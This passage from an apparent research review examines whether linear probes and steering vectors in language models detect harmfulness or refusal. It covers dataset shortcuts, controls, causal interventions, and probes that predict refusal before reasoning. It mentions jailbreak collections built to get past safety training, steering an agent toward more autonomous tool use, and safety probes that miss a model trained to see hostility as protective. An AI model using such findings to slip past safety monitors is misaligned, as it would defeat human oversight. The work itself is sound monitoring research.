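| Order kept | −0.5, −0.7, −0.9 | −1.5, −1.8, −2.0 | 0% | 100% | 1 |
| Order lost | −0.5, −0.7, −0.9 | −0.4, −0.6, −1.0 | 0% | 100% | 4/9 = 0.44 |

Moving the threshold to −1.2 completely fixes the first probe, but no threshold makes the second one useful. Both probes get the same result on a test set with only harmful prompts, and in this case their accuracy on harmless prompts doesn't distinguish them either.

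The published accuracies do put limits on the AUROC. Suppose a probe catches a share t of the harmful prompts and wrongly flags a share f of the harmless ones. Pairs with the harmful prompt above the threshold and the harmless one below it are certainly in the right order, and they make up t(1 − f) of all pairs. Pairs the other way round are certainly in the wrong order, and make up f(1 − t). The rest could go either way, so

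t(1 − f) ≤ AUROC ≤ 1 − f(1 − t)

For Gemma-3-27b-it, t is 0 on HarmBench, and the 89.8% accuracy on Dolly gives f = 0.102. The AUROC for HarmBench against Dolly could therefore be anything from 0 to about 0.90, so the probe may rank the examples fairly well despite scoring 0.0% on HarmBench.

The probe would still make a poor alarm. It scored 10.2% of the Dolly prompts higher than every HarmBench prompt, so any threshold low enough to catch even one HarmBench prompt would flag at least that share of Dolly. Anyone deploying a probe also has to set the threshold before unfamiliar prompts arrive, so it is a failure for them if the right threshold moves.

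Two later studies of Llama-3.1-8B show how much accuracy at a fixed threshold and AUROC can differ. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained a probe on many collections but not HarmBench, and it caught 43% of the HarmBench prompts at the fixed threshold. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, also left HarmBench out of training but measured how its prompts ranked against a shared pool of harmless ones, and found an AUROC of 0.81. The two probes differ in their training data and settings, so this is not a clean comparison, but it suggests that much of the information carries over to a new collection even when accuracy is below 50%.

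The same doubt applies to the rewritten requests. A probe that flags "How to make a bread" may still give "How to make a bomb" a much higher score. Wang and colleagues also plotted the activations along their directions of greatest variation and found that the harmful originals lay close to their harmless rewrites. But those directions might not include the one that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. In the 12 small models that Llorente-Saguer studied, the harm direction was on average 82 degrees from the main direction of variation among harmless prompts, so a plot along that main direction would hardly show it.

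### What the models could tell when asked

A model may represent harmfulness even when a probe trained on it learns a shortcut, because the probe learns whatever is easiest to learn from its training data. Wang and colleagues asked three of the same models directly whether each prompt was malicious, and the models answered correctly for 96.5% to 100% of the prompts in every collection tested, including HarmBench. They conclude that the fault lies with the probes, not with the models' understanding.

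That conclusion is probably right, but the test is a little easy. It used four collections of plainly harmful or plainly harmless prompts, the kind of data on which word counts had done so well. The rewritten requests and XSTest would have been a harder test, since a model that answered "yes" to every alarming word would fail there. Asking the models directly does show that their answers don't depend on which collection a probe was trained on.

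What the model is asked to do also affects how well a probe detects harmfulness. David and Fomin added a short instruction after the user's message, telling the model to start its response by classifying the input, and took the activation at the end of that instruction. They tested three models, always on a collection that the probe had not been trained on. On HarmBench, the AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B rose from 0.81 to 0.91. The average gain over nine collections was 3.8 points in Llama and 3.2 in Gemma-4-12B, but only 0.6 in Qwen3.5-9B, where the probe was already close to the maximum. Adding an unrelated fact about the ocean or a reminder to read carefully did not improve Llama's average.

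One version of the instruction called the classes "malicious" and "benign", and the other called them "A" and "B" with no explanation. In Llama and Gemma, the probe ranked prompts about equally well with either version, so the gain doesn't come from putting the word "malicious" next to the request. Its source is less clear, since the second version doesn't mention sorting by harm. Naming the real classes helped only at a strict false-alarm rate. David and Fomin claim only that the instruction makes the probe's readings carry over better to new data, not that the improved probe reads harmfulness.

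### How a collection gives the label away

Researchers usually take harmful prompts from one collection and harmless prompts from another, so any difference between the collections predicts the label. Llorente-Saguer's data is an extreme case, in which full stops distinguish the harmful AdvBench prompts from the harmless Alpaca ones.

Fomin measured the problem on 105,000 prompts from 18 collections, including plain harmful requests, attempts to trick a model and instructions hidden in documents. Six of the collections were entirely malicious and five entirely benign, so a probe could label prompts from those eleven correctly just by recognising the collection. A classifier could identify a prompt's collection from the raw activation about 89% of the time. When training and test prompts came from the same collections, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996. It fell to 0.912 when Fomin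 left one collection out of training at a time and tested on it. Across four models, the gap between the two scores ranged from 8 to 16.5 points.

Accuracy also fell, by 12.5 points, on collections with a real mixture of malicious and benign examples, so the all-malicious and all-benign collections don't explain the whole gap. The usual fixes, such as giving some examples more weight or removing the part of the activation that identifies the collection, didn't close it.

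Fomin also looked for the features responsible, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features out of many thousands, each ideally with one meaning. If w is a feature's weight in the full classifier and w₋ᵢ is its weight when the classifier learns without collection i, the feature's retention is

r = minᵢ (w₋ᵢ / w)

If a feature's weight drops from 0.8 to 0.1 when the collection of office emails is removed, its retention is 0.125, and it probably tracks emails more than attacks. By this measure, 28% to 44% of the most important features were shortcuts. David and Fomin point out that the earlier work did not find that these shortcuts caused the gap.

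Llorente-Saguer's results are the main evidence on the other side. After removing the punctuation, he fitted a direction on AdvBench and Alpaca in 12 models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters, then tested it on held-out harmful collections. The average AUROC was 0.961 for HarmBench and 0.962 for JailbreakBench against Alpaca, and 0.979 and 0.975 against the safe prompts in XSTest. His study differs from that of Wang and colleagues in its models, its training data, and whether the result depends on a threshold, so the two may not conflict as directly as they appear to.

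The training data may matter most. AdvBench and HarmBench consist largely of commands, so a probe trained on one has learned from sentences phrased like those in the other. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, and Alpaca mostly of instructions. A probe that learned to separate questions from instructions would do very well on those two, but it would classify HarmBench's commands as harmless, along with Alpaca's instructions. This can't be the full explanation, because Dolly contains many questions and the probes classified most of its prompts as harmless.

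XSTest's safe prompts are meant to be mistaken for harmful ones, yet Llorente-Saguer's direction separated all three harmful collections from XSTest better than from Alpaca. XSTest prompts are short questions, and that form may have made them easier to separate.

### Commands and statements

One forum post argues that the refusal direction is mostly about grammar. Its author used pairs of phrases such as "I can't" and "Of course" to compute a direction between refusing and complying in nine models, the largest of them Llama-3.1-8B. The author then wrote 20 sets of four sentences, independently varying whether the content is harmful and whether the sentence is a command or a statement. One set has a command to write a tutorial on making a bomb, the same command for a candle, and a statement about each.

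For each factor, the author computed how much of the variation in the sentences' scores went with it:

partial η² = SS(factor) / (SS(factor) + SS(error))

SS is the sum of squared deviations, and the error term is the variation that neither factor explains. Grammatical form averaged 0.638 and harmful content 0.083. In 77% of the comparisons, the harmless version scored higher than the harmful one. The author then tried to isolate content by building a direction only from pairs of commands, such as the bomb command minus the candle command. On that direction, the values were 0.613 for form and 0.006 for content.

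The second result is less damaging than it looks. Its direction was the first principal component of the 20 differences, which is the line along which they vary most. Principal component analysis normally starts by subtracting the average. Here the average is the difference in means between harmful and harmless commands, which most researchers would call the harmfulness direction. Subtracting it leaves only how the 20 topics differ from one another, and there is no reason for that to track harm. The direction in the first result has a different weakness. It comes from phrases that open a response, not from requests, so it isn't the direction that Arditi and colleagues studied.

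This single post, with 80 test sentences, is not enough to establish that models have no linear representation of harm. But its practical warning is sound. Grammar strongly affects activations, so if most of the harmful training prompts are commands and most of the harmless ones are not, a probe can learn the difference in grammar.

### Controls and what they rule out

*Matched pairs* are the most direct remedy. If every harmful request has a harmless partner with the same grammar and length, those properties can no longer predict the label. The changed word still can, so a probe trained on pairs that swap "bomb" for "bread" may learn only to recognise dangerous nouns. To prevent this, some pairs have to share the same alarming words but differ in whether the request is harmful, such as "How do I kill a Python process?" and "How do I kill my neighbour's python?"

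We can check the matching with a network that has not learned anything yet. Maruyama and Pace computed harm directions at 39 points in the training of Olmo 3 7B, starting close to its random initial weights. With harmful prompts from the BeaverTails collection and harmless ones from Alpaca, the AUROC was very high from the start, before the model could have learned anything about harm. With the harmful requests from Wang and colleagues and their harmless rewrites, it started near chance and tended to rise during training. We would expect this if the pairs remove most of the shortcuts and the model gradually learns something about content. With the rephrased rewrites, the early scores were high again, because only one side had been rephrased, which created a new difference between the two.

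Rewording alone does not replace matching. Maruyama and Pace also had a language model rewrite their test prompts with different vocabulary. Early scores fell for some categories of harm but stayed near the maximum for violence and privacy violations, even at the start.

*Text-only baselines* test whether the activations are needed. Word counts, length and punctuation are easy to try. If a word-count classifier matches the probe, there is no evidence that the probe reads anything more than words. If the probe does clearly better on the same unseen collections, word counts alone can't explain its performance. Llorente-Saguer tried perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts a text. Its AUROC was below 0.78 in every model and it caught fewer than 5% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-alarm rate, so the harm direction in that study was not just picking out unusual sentences.

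*Including all four combinations of harm and refusal* in the data prevents a probe that detects refusal from being mistaken for one that detects harmfulness, but it doesn't control for grammar or the style of a collection. Zhao and colleagues needed the unusual combinations to separate harmfulness from refusal, and text-only classifiers need them too. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, examined the data behind WildGuard, the moderation tool described earlier. The data contains 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts, and none of those refusals is labelled harmful. Classifiers trained on these examples tended to treat the language of refusal as proof of safety, even when the response contained harmful content. Two classifiers trained on a wider range of safe responses were much less prone to this error.

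*Held-out categories and collections* test whether the probe relies on style. Leaving a category such as fraud out of training shows whether the probe has learned more than the vocabulary of the topics it saw. But the held-out category may come from the same source as the others and share its quirks, so the source has to be left out too. Even separate sources can share a style, as AdvBench and HarmBench do in phrasing requests as commands. The choice of layer and token must not depend on the held-out results either. Fomin's probe caught 43% of HarmBench prompts at the last token of the user's message and 65% at the end of the chat template, but on another collection it caught 71% and 29% at the same two positions. Picking the better position for each collection after seeing the results would overstate how well the probe generalises.

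*Detectors that need no training* avoid the labelled collections. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used single neurons as detectors. A neuron is a unit of an MLP that computes a number from the activation, multiplies a fixed vector by it, and adds the result to the residual stream. The researchers chose neurons by looking at the passages that make them fire most strongly, automatic descriptions of them, and what they contribute to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

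A neuron found this way wasn't fitted to AdvBench or Alpaca, so it can't have learned to tell them apart. Trained classifiers may get part of their lead from shortcuts of that kind, though it could equally come from combining many weak signals. A neuron can still respond to wording, because some neurons fire on particular words. It may also respond to unrelated things. The companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), describes a neuron that contributes the name "John" both for a password-cracking tool and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The post reports that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. But a detector depends on when the neuron fires, so firing on unrelated inputs would still produce false alarms.

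None of these controls shows that the model uses what the probe reads, which takes an intervention.

### The model's judgement and the harm itself

Even a probe that passed every one of these tests and read the model's judgement of harm without error would not measure the harm itself. The activations depend on the text and on what the model learned in training, while the harm depends on what happens afterwards. If a locksmith and a burglar type the same question about opening a door without a key, in the same context, the model's activations will be the same for both, so no probe on them can give the two requests different scores.

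The model can also misjudge the text it has. When Wang and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct about the HarmBench prompts, it called 3.5% of them harmless. A probe that perfectly predicted those answers would miss the same 3.5%. If a request concerns a danger the model has never learned about, its activations may contain no sign of danger. In a related experiment on a model's own conduct, *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) found that probes caught a model trained to be hostile but mostly missed one trained to treat the same hostility as protective.

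A probe trained on human labels might identify harmful requests more accurately than the model does. For instance, it could learn that requests on some topic are usually harmful even though the model does not recognise them as harmful. The probe would then be better at detecting harmful requests but worse at measuring what the model recognises, and its accuracy against the labels would not show this. The labels are also judgements, and annotators of the *WildGuard* data agreed only moderately about which requests were harmful.

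A monitor that relies on the model's own judgement will miss harmful requests that the model judges harmless. A separate classifier at least adds a second judgement. In Llorente-Saguer's comparison, two such classifiers with 7 and 8 billion parameters caught 99.6% and 93.2% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-alarm rate, while the better of his probe directions caught about 80%. He applied his probes to models much smaller than these classifiers, so the figures don't show that text classifiers beat probes in general.

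## How can one tell whether the model uses what the probe reads?

An accurate harmfulness probe shows that the activations contain information that separates harmful requests from harmless ones (*presence*). It does not show that the model's answer depends on that information (*use*), or that the direction it reads represents harmfulness inside the model rather than something that usually accompanies it (*meaning*). The temperature of a car's bonnet is good evidence of whether someone has just driven the car, but cooling the bonnet doesn't stop the engine. Similarly, a direction in a language model can carry reliable information that nothing later in the network depends on.

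A model can use a direction that has the wrong label. If removing a "harmfulness direction" stops a model from refusing, the model depends on something along that direction, but that something may be an alarming tone or the refusal itself rather than the danger of the request.

### Control tasks and amnesic probing

Researchers worked out the difference between a model containing information and using it on older language models, which they probed mostly for grammar. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang pointed out that an accurate probe may have learned the task itself instead of reading the answer from the model. As a *control task*, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. The model can't have represented these labels, so the probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy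 on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. A probe that gets 95% of real labels and 90% of random ones right has a selectivity of only 5 points, so its 95% accuracy is poor evidence about what the model represents.

Harm probes can easily memorise their training examples. Arditi and colleagues computed their directions from 256 instructions, while an activation in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 coordinates. With so few examples, a linear classifier can almost always fit any assignment of labels perfectly, even a random one, so it should be judged only by its performance on new examples. Repeating the whole procedure with shuffled labels shows how high a score can arise by chance, for instance from picking the best of 30 layers.

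Control tasks only test whether information is present in the activations. To test whether the model uses it, Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced *amnesic probing* in 2021. They fitted a probe for a property such as part of speech, removed the probe's direction from the activations, fitted a new probe to what was left, and repeated this until no linear probe could recover the property. The repetition is important because removing one direction can leave plenty of readable information behind, as it did with the harm probes of Shah and colleagues. They then compared how much the model's predictions had changed with the effect of removing the same number of random directions. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, credit this work with showing that a probe's accuracy need not reflect how much the information matters to the model's behaviour.

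### What each intervention can show

| Intervention | If the behaviour changes | If it does not change |
|---|---|---|
| Add a direction | The addition is sufficient to cause the behaviour in this context | The strength, layer, token or context may be wrong |
| Remove a direction | The behaviour needs something along that direction | The same information may exist elsewhere |
| Copy an activation from another run | The copied part carries a difference that affects the answer | Later layers may ignore it or get the information from other tokens |
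| Switch off an attention head | The head contributes to the behaviour | Other heads may compensate |

Adding a direction shows that the model can refuse by this route, but not that it normally does. Removing a direction comes closer to testing normal operation, but a component of zero may lie outside the range that real requests produce. The model may then behave differently because its later layers receive unusual input, rather than because it has lost particular information. Replacing the component with its average over harmless requests disrupts the model less.

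Copying between runs, usually known as activation patching, uses only values that have occurred naturally. An experimenter runs the model on two matched requests, such as "How do I kill a Python process?" (A) and "How do I kill my neighbour's python?" (B), and moves part of B's activation into the run on A. To move only the part along a direction r̂, the experimenter computes

x′ = x_A + r̂(r̂ · (x_B − x_A))

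The result is often expressed as the share of the gap between the two runs that the copy closes:

recovery = (y_patched − y_A) / (y_B − y_A)

Suppose y is the chance of refusal, and it is 5% for the request about the process, 85% for the request about the neighbour's pet, and 45% after the copy. Recovery is then 40/80, or 0.5. Comparing this with the recovery from copying the whole activation shows how much of the effect passes through the direction. Reblitz-Richardson ran this kind of experiment on matched pairs of requests.

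An experimenter can locate a component, rather than a direction in the activations, by setting the output of one attention head to zero and measuring the change. Each attention step has several heads, which work in parallel and gather different information from earlier tokens. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers. If two heads do the same job, testing them one at a time can make both look unimportant.

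The choice of tokens matters for all these methods. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (Yap, 2026) steered a Qwen 3.5 model acting as an agent with tools. Adding a vector for autonomy at every token raised the average number of tool calls per scenario, not counting requests to the user for help, from 0.3 to 2.1, an effect of 1.01 standard deviations (Cohen's d). Adding the vector only during prompt processing gave an effect of 0.61, and adding it only while the model wrote its response gave 0.02, so a test on the response alone would have missed the vector's effect on tool calls.

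### Four controls

Any large enough change to an activation alters the output, so an experiment needs random directions of equal length for comparison. Shafran and Geva found that the output responded only about 38% more to small steps of fixed length along probe directions than along random ones, and about 90% more along difference-in-means directions. Random directions can be too easy a comparison, because real activations hardly vary along most of them. A direction fitted to shuffled labels, or to an unrelated property of the same prompts, is a stricter test.

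Experimenters need to test several steering strengths because the effect may not grow steadily. In Yap's experiment, the unsteered model made no tool call in 38% of scenarios. With a vector for eagerness to use tools, that share rose to 58% at strength 2 but fell to 26% at strength 3, where the model made about three times as many calls as without steering. An experimenter who stopped at strength 2 would have concluded that the vector reduces tool use. The autonomy vector worked at strengths 2 and 3, but above 5 the model made no tool calls in any scenario.

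A collapse like that is easy to notice, but milder damage may not be, so steering experiments also need *a check of general ability*. The post *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* reports that steering often makes a model perform much worse and that many studies measure this poorly. It recommends running shortened versions of standard benchmarks and checking how well the steered model still predicts good text. A model may stop giving dangerous instructions only because it can no longer write coherently, and that result would tell researchers nothing about harm.

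The most informative control for what a direction means is to measure an outcome that rival interpretations predict differently. In the reply inversion test, for example, recognising harm and refusing lead to opposite answers. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) did something similar for risk in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*. They applied the same steering at the same strength while four models filled in questionnaires about their appetite for risk and while the same models performed risk-taking tasks. A vector that represented a general willingness to take risks should have changed both, but largely separate directions controlled the models' self-descriptions and their behaviour. Testing only one of these would therefore have made the label "risk-taking" seem more accurate than it was.

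### Readable information with little effect

Several recent experiments ran a probe and an intervention on the same property and got different answers. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) studied models that answer a trivia question correctly and then abandon the answer when the user objects. They took questions where a model sometimes switched to a wrong answer and sometimes kept the correct one, and used the difference in mean activations between the two outcomes as a direction. Comparing outcomes within each question prevents the direction from simply separating hard questions from easy ones. They tested the direction on held-out questions and compared its AUROC with a threshold from shuffled labels. They then removed the direction at every layer in three models.

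| Model | AUROC | Shuffled-label threshold | Wrong switches before removal | Change after removal, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | 0.580 | 24.0% | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | 0.602 | 21.2% | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | 0.574 | 17.8% | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |

All three directions beat the threshold, but removing them had a clear effect only in Qwen2.5-7B. Aamir and Bin Adil emphasise the smallest model, whose direction is statistically significant but, in their interpretation, does nothing. However, that model's interval includes a drop of 4.8 points, the effect they found in Qwen2.5-7B, so the experiment can't rule out that removal has the same effect in both. Llama is the better example, because its interval excludes a drop of that size, though about 13% of its responses, with and without the removal, fell into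 repetitive loops caused by the software used for the intervention. Three models are also too few to confirm the suggestion that a probe's strength predicts the effect of removing its direction.

Yap compared two traits that probes on the same layer of the same model predicted almost equally well, explaining 79.5% of the variation in the labels for risk calibration and 79.2% for eagerness to use tools. The two resulting vectors were almost at right angles. Steering with the tool-use vector increased tool calls other than asking for help, with an effect of 0.39. The risk vector had no such effect at any strength and mostly suppressed activity, leaving 70% of scenarios without any tool call. One weakness of the comparison is that its main outcomes, how often the model asked for help and how often it used other tools, are natural measures of tool use but only indirect measures of risk. The trait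 names also may not describe what the effective vectors changed, because all five vectors in the study mainly shifted the model along a single scale, from deferring to the user to acting independently.

Attention heads provide a similar comparison on a larger scale. Yan and Yao (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, looked for the heads of Llama-3.1-8B that affect whether it writes code with security flaws. They trained a probe on each head to tell safe code from vulnerable code, and took the 256 heads with the most accurate probes. They then switched off each of these heads in turn and measured how much the model's preference for safe code changed. With δ for the average log-probability per token of the safe version minus that of the vulnerable version, a head's causal effect is

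Δ = average of (δ without the head − δ with the whole model)

A negative Δ means the head promotes safe code. For all five kinds of flaw, the rank correlation between a head's probe accuracy and its causal effect was close to zero, between −0.07 and +0.02. The most influential head was never among the 60 heads with the most accurate probes. The correlations somewhat understate the connection, because testing only heads with good probes narrows the range of accuracies, which weakens any correlation.

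Yan and Yao then steered the model towards safe code, once at the heads with the most accurate probes and once at the heads with the largest causal effects. The table gives the share of programs with the flaw.

| Kind of flaw | No steering | Heads chosen by probe | Heads chosen by causal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 54.9% | 52.9% | 17.6% |
| Code injection | 51.0% | 45.1% | 33.3% |
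| Path traversal | 32.9% | 34.3% | 27.1% |
| Unsafe deserialisation | 64.7% | 23.5% | 19.6% |
| Improper certificate validation | 5.9% | 9.8% | 7.8% |

Choosing heads by causal effect made a very large difference for cross-site scripting and very little for unsafe deserialisation. Some of the difference may come from steering strength, which the researchers chose separately for each method and flaw using the test results. For cross-site scripting, they steered twice as strongly at the causally chosen heads. The share of programs that did what the task required also fell, from 90.2% to 78.4% for cross-site scripting and from 25.5% to 9.8% for code injection, so some programs may have lost their flaw only because they stopped working.

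The result closest to harmfulness concerns probes for truth. Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, asked Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. The models accepted 41% to 89% of the falsehoods that people believed at the time, compared with 3% to 6% without the persona, and the truth probes' readings also moved towards "true". Removing the truth directions reduced the persona's effect by only 0% to 13%, which suggests that the persona changes the answers mostly without using the directions the probes read. Another probe, placed where the model gives its answer, had a correlation of 0.82 to 0.94 with the answers but accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect.

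The persona therefore seems to change the probe's reading and the answer through mostly separate mechanisms. Ghosh is less certain about the mechanism than about the effect, and tested only linear probes, so the models could still be using a representation of truth that those probes miss. A related post, *When Role Playing Do Models Believe What They Say*, makes the probe's readings easier to interpret by comparing two kinds of statements that are false today and cover the same topics: those the persona would have believed and those it would not. A probe that only reacted to old-fashioned subjects would respond to both kinds alike.

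Readings can thus correlate strongly with behaviour even when the behaviour does not depend on what the probe reads. In other cases the behaviour does depend on it. For example, refusals returned when Chowdhury and colleagues restored the harm signal that fictional settings had weakened. One could not have distinguished this case from that of the scholar in 1500 using the probe readings alone.

### Why accuracy and influence come apart

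Shafran and Geva offer an explanation for these dissociations. Take a concept such as refusal and a list of words that express it. Let r_c be 1 for each word on the list and 0 for every other word, and let p be the model's probabilities for the next word. Adding a small vector v to an activation changes the scores of all words by approximately Jv, where the matrix J contains the sensitivity of each score to each coordinate. The probability of the listed words then changes by approximately

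Cov_p(r_c, Jv) = σ_p(Jv) × σ_p(r_c) × Corr_p(r_c, Jv)

where covariance, standard deviation and correlation run over the vocabulary, weighted by p. Shafran and Geva name the three factors capacity, responsiveness and alignment. Capacity measures how much the step affects the scores of words at all. Responsiveness measures how open the current context is to the concept, and alignment whether the step favours the listed words over others.

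Responsiveness depends only on the total probability q of the listed words. Because r_c is either 0 or 1, its standard deviation is √(q(1 − q)), which is 0.5 when q is 50% and about 0.1 when q is 1%. The same step, with the same capacity and alignment, therefore changes the probability of refusal about five times as much for a borderline request as for one that the model is almost certain to answer. Testing a refusal direction only on harmless requests can make it seem to have no effect.

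In experiments with 50 concepts and four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, low capacity cut the effect of an intervention by 84% and low responsiveness cut it by 95%. With low alignment, adding a concept's direction could make the concept less likely to appear. Alignment also depended on the context, so a direction's causal influence isn't a fixed property that an experimenter can measure once. The step that best promoted a concept in one text had at most 40% of the best possible alignment in another.

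Capacity was concentrated in very few directions. The effective number of dimensions the output depended on was about 23 to 47, roughly 1% of the residual stream. An ordinary probe can use directions outside these, because its training rewards any difference that separates the two groups. Shafran and Geva therefore trained *causal probes*, whose weights had to lie within the 128 directions with the highest capacity. Their median accuracy in detecting a concept was 90.4%, compared with 93.8% for ordinary probes. Steering scores, which combined expression of the concept with fluency, improved by 17% in Llama-3.1-8B and by 118% in Gemma-2-9B.

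In these models, nearly all the readable information was in directions that affect the output, but the ordinary probes also gave weight to other directions. If one probe's direction fails to steer, that is therefore evidence about the direction, but it doesn't prove that the model ignores the property. Using the difference in means may be a simple remedy, since it often steered about as well as the causal probes. That fits Marks and Tegmark's results with true and false statements.

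### When separation does predict steering

Other studies find that the way activations separate is a good guide to whether steering will work. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families on 38 datasets about personality, truthfulness and safety. Each item has a prompt, an answer that shows the target behaviour and one that does not. For each dataset and layer, they computed a difference in means r and a signal-to-noise ratio,

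SNR = ‖r‖² / (Tr Σ₊ + Tr Σ₋)

in which Tr Σ₊ and Tr Σ₋ are the total variances within the two groups, summed over all coordinates. They measured steerability as a slope, the average change in the model's preference for the target answer per unit of steering strength. The correlation between the two was 0.76 overall and between 0.69 and 0.82 in individual models. It stayed at 0.74 after they controlled for differences between datasets or between layers.

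They also built artificial activations with a known true direction and added other features as noise. The ratio closely tracked how well the difference in means recovered the true direction, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Steering may therefore fail on some datasets because interference has pulled the estimated vector away from the true direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a thesis by Joschka Braun, is compatible with this explanation. It tested Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 datasets and found that steering was more reliable when the differences between individual pairs of examples pointed the same way.

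These results conflict with the dissociations less than they seem to, partly because the signal-to-noise ratio doesn't measure a probe's accuracy. The four activations in the first section's example have group means 2 apart, so ‖r‖² is 4. The variances add up to 0.5 within each group, or 1 in total, so the ratio is 4/1 = 4. If we add 100 coordinates that vary at random with variance 1 in both groups, the ratio drops to about 4/201, or 0.02, but a probe that reads only the first coordinate still classifies every example correctly. A high ratio means that the difference between the groups is large compared with the variation within them. A probe can be accurate even when the ratio is low, by finding a small but consistent difference.

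The correlation of 0.76 between separation and steerability accounts for 58% of the variation in steerability, so some well-separated behaviours will steer badly. Separation is most informative when a researcher uses differences in means, compares many behaviours, and judges the result by a choice between two given answers, as Bhattarai and Alhanai did. They did not test free text or fluency, and they caution that their correlations do not show that separation causes steerability. Aamir and Bin Adil's results partly agree with theirs, since the best-separated direction was the only one whose removal had a clear effect.

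Separation can't settle what a direction means. A direction that mixes harm with refusal can have a high ratio and steer well.

### One vector, four tasks

The most direct challenge to inferring what a vector represents from the behaviour it steers comes from John Hewitt, who co-authored the control tasks. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, a note published in November, Hewitt (2026) used an optimisation procedure to find a single steering vector that produces four different behaviours, one of which is writing with negative sentiment. At each of four strengths, the vector produces a different one of these behaviours and not the other three.

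The linear representation hypothesis holds that a language model represents high-level concepts as directions in its activation space. In the version Hewitt examines, a longer vector along a direction represents more of the same concept, and the sum of two vectors represents both concepts together. The four-strength vector is a counterexample to the claim about length. Hewitt found a counterexample to the claim about sums in two vectors that each steer for a different task, but whose sum steers for an unrelated third task.

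A few neurons are enough to show how strength can select a behaviour. Suppose three neurons respond to the same direction, each starting at a different strength, and together contribute

f(α) = max(0, α − 1) − 2 max(0, α − 2) + max(0, α − 3)

This is 0 up to strength 1, rises to 1 at strength 2, falls back to 0 at strength 3, and stays there. If f promotes gloomy language, the direction will do so only around strength 2, and another three neurons could promote something else around strength 5. This is only an illustration, but networks contain many thousands of neurons, and an optimiser could find such combinations among them.

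An obvious objection is that vectors found by optimisation are unnatural. A difference in means summarises how real activations differ, while an optimiser searches thousands of dimensions for anything that produces the desired output. Hewitt anticipates this and replies that averages in high-dimensional spaces are odd objects too, that optimised vectors steer better, and that anyone who relies on naturalness should define it. This is a fair reply about steering, but a difference in means also provides evidence that real requests differ along it, which an optimised vector does not. Successful steering then adds to that evidence. Hewitt also accepts that some directions may behave linearly, at least in some contexts. The note therefore doesn't overturn the finding that a direction can control refusal, but it shows that successful steering at one strength is compatible with very different accounts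 of what the direction represents.

Different vectors can also produce the same behaviour. Braun derived steering vectors for the same behaviours from seven styles of prompt, and the vectors worked about equally well despite pointing in clearly different directions. Shukla, in *Behavior Is Not Representation*, used sparse autoencoders to break steering vectors for 950 concepts in a small Gemma model into features. If a vector contained its concept, the matching feature should have been among its 20 strongest, but this happened at most 0.4% of the time, which was no better than chance. The autoencoders may partly explain this result, since a match can also be missing because they split the concept up or because a feature has the wrong description.

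When steering along a harmfulness direction, the strengths that matter most are those that real requests produce. The distance between the average harmful and the average harmless request gives a natural scale, and steering far beyond it may trigger behaviour unrelated to how the model handles requests. If the direction represents harmfulness rather than refusal or an alarming tone, adding it within that range should raise the model's own assessment of danger in a reply inversion test. The increase should be gradual and hold across different kinds of harm and different wordings.

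## What can be read before the model has written any reasoning?

Ri and colleagues trained a probe on the activation of the first reasoning token to find out how well they could predict a refusal before a model reasons. They used four open reasoning models with 7 to 20 billion parameters: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B.

### The first-token probe

The harmful prompts had to be difficult because some of these models refuse nearly everything in the standard collections. Of the 2,500 harmful prompts, 2,000 came from WildJailbreak, which disguises harmful requests to get past safety training. The other 500 came from FORTRESS, a set of expert-written prompts about threats to national security and public safety. The 6,750 harmless prompts came from five collections, most of them designed to provoke mistaken refusals.

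Each model wrote one reasoning trace and one response per prompt. Four guard models, which are classifiers that moderate chatbot conversations, then voted on whether each response was a refusal.

Ri and colleagues standardised each coordinate of the final-layer activation, projected the result onto the 100 directions in which the training activations varied most, and trained a logistic regression on those 100 numbers. They split the prompts into five parts and scored each part with a probe trained on the other four, using the threshold that gave the highest balanced accuracy on those four.

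The table shows how often the models made mistakes and how well the probe ranked all the prompts together. The refusal rates for harmless prompts come from a pool of 2,885 that the researchers later enlarged. The last column is for a control classifier that received only the first word of the reasoning.

| Model | Harmful prompts answered | Harmless prompts refused | AUROC, activation | AUROC, first word |
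|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% | 6.0% | 0.971 | 0.499 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% | 21.2% | 0.949 | 0.500 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% | 38.5% | 0.897 | 0.515 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% | 44.9% | 0.939 | 0.601 |

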